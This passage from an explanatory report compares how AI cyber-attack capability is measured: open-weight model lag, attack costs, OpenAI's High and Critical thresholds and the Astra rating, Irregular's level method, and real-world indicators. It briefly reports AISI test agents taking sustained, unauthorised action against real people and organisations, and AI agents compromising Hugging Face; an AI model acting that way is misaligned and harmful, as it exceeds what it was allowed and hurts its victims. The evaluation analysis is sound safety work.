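A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller gap in capability. Suppose open-weight models go from 8 months behind to 5.5, the midpoints of AISI's two ranges, while the doubling time of the closed models' horizon falls from 8 months to 4.7. The closed models' horizon would go from twice as long as the open-weight models' to about 2.25 times as long (2 to the power 5.5/4.7), so the gap in task length would grow even though the lag shrank.

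Measuring the lag in months is usually more useful for planning defences. A hospital that needs six months to replace vulnerable software can compare that directly with a lag of four to seven months. But it can't rely on the lag staying the same. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Money can matter as well as time. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these on the range, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

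### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

None of these four measures has an agreed point at which a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its own threshold in words. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model at this level needs adequate safeguards before release.

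The Critical level concerns zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model reaches this level if it can find such flaws and build working exploits for them, at every severity and without human help, in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

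These definitions are much closer to the feared harm than the percentage of exercises solved, but they contain no numbers. OpenAI says its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance to show that a model may have reached a level, but the framework doesn't list them. An internal Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Finishing The Last Ones would be some evidence, but it wouldn't satisfy either definition because the network isn't well protected.

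OpenAI had treated earlier models as High since February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, so it took some precautions based on the uncertainty alone. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

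OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) classed Astra as Critical and described three pieces of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the software flaws in that benchmark during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working exploits.

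The perfect score contributed least to the decision. ExploitBench supplies flaws that people have already found, whereas a Critical rating requires a model to find new ones, so even a score of 100% can't show that a model qualifies. The expert assessments tested almost exactly what the definition describes, but the published evidence leaves some of it unproven. OpenAI's definition refers to many critical systems, but the published examples cover only one browser and one operating system. The definition also requires the model to work without human help, but OpenAI doesn't explain how much the experts guided the model. The company may have more evidence than it published. Given what Astra had already done, calling it Critical was a sensible precaution.

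### Turning test results into a level

Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, proposes a more mechanical method in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. The evaluator sorts tests into levels of difficulty, runs each test several times, and plots the success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

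Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of attempts at level 3, 20% at level 4 and none at level 5. If we draw straight lines between those points, its capability level is 4.5 at a chosen success rate of 10%, and 3.25 at 50%. METR similarly reads its time horizon off a curve, but uses hours instead of difficulty levels. Hours have equal steps and Irregular's levels may not, so 4.5 isn't necessarily halfway in difficulty between levels 4 and 5.

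The resulting number doesn't measure risk, so Irregular uses a separate threat model to work out which capabilities an attack requires, and at what level. Several combinations may be sufficient, and an AI model is dangerous if it has any one of them. The ability to write convincing fraudulent emails isn't enough by itself to attack a large company, but a model that can also move through a network, even at a basic level, is much more dangerous.

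Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the FrontierCyber suite (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The suite therefore still has plenty of room to measure stronger models, but we can't infer from these percentages that OpenAI's Critical level lies between them.

OpenAI's definitions and Irregular's method would work better together. For example, OpenAI could define one difficulty level as finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems, specify ten such systems, and decide in advance how many a Critical model must break into. Gekker and colleagues at Irregular (then called Pattern Labs) argue that people should settle disputes about a threshold while designing the evaluation, before seeing the results. Words like "many" and "hardened" in OpenAI's definitions leave much of the dispute to be settled afterward.

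### Real-world indicators

Some people doubt that any of these tests reveal much about danger. Epoch AI reports that sceptics of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview pointed to GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and whose launch didn't cause a catastrophe. If the worry is about harm, it seems natural to put harm itself on the y-axis and track security incidents, newly disclosed software flaws or the price of insurance against cyberattacks. These indicators avoid the gap between a simulated network and a real one, but each has other problems:

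| Indicator | Why it arrives late | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | Victims may take months to notice a break-in, and longer to report it | Reporting rules, the number of attackers, better defences |
| Disclosed flaws | Software makers usually get time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it | Defenders searching harder, more software to search |
| Insurance premiums | Insurers reprice when policies come up for renewal | Competition between insurers, past claims, what the policy covers |

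Delay is a bigger problem when capabilities grow quickly. If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an indicator that arrives a year late describes models with about a sixth of the current horizon, and a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model next week.

The confounders can also hide a real change. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and victims report half of the successes, which gives 25 reported incidents. If AI then doubles the number of attempts while better security halves the success rate, the count is still 25, even though defenders have had to work much harder to keep up.

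The number of disclosed flaws is even harder to interpret, because a rise could mean that attackers have more flaws to exploit or that they will soon have fewer. When OpenAI told the software's maintainers about the two unknown flaws that Astra had found, it raised the count and made the software safer. AISI also notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

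The lack of reported attacks since GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence, for similar reasons. OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped misuse, few criminals may have tried, or attacks may not have come to light yet. A confirmed incident is more informative. The compromise of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could break into a real company's systems, which no simulated range can show. AISI disclosed an incident from its own cyber testing in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. But these incidents show only that such actions are possible. Without knowing how many agents tried and failed, nobody can calculate a success rate or estimate a trend.

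Authorised attacks on real systems could provide some of the missing information. Companies already hire people to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and AISI plans to track how well AI does at this work and at finding flaws in real software. An evaluator would know which model attacked, what defences it faced and how often it failed, and wouldn't have to wait for a criminal to succeed. Incident counts and insurance premiums could provide a slower check. If models kept getting better at breaking into defended networks while losses stayed flat for several years, that would be good evidence that something other than AI capability was limiting the harm.
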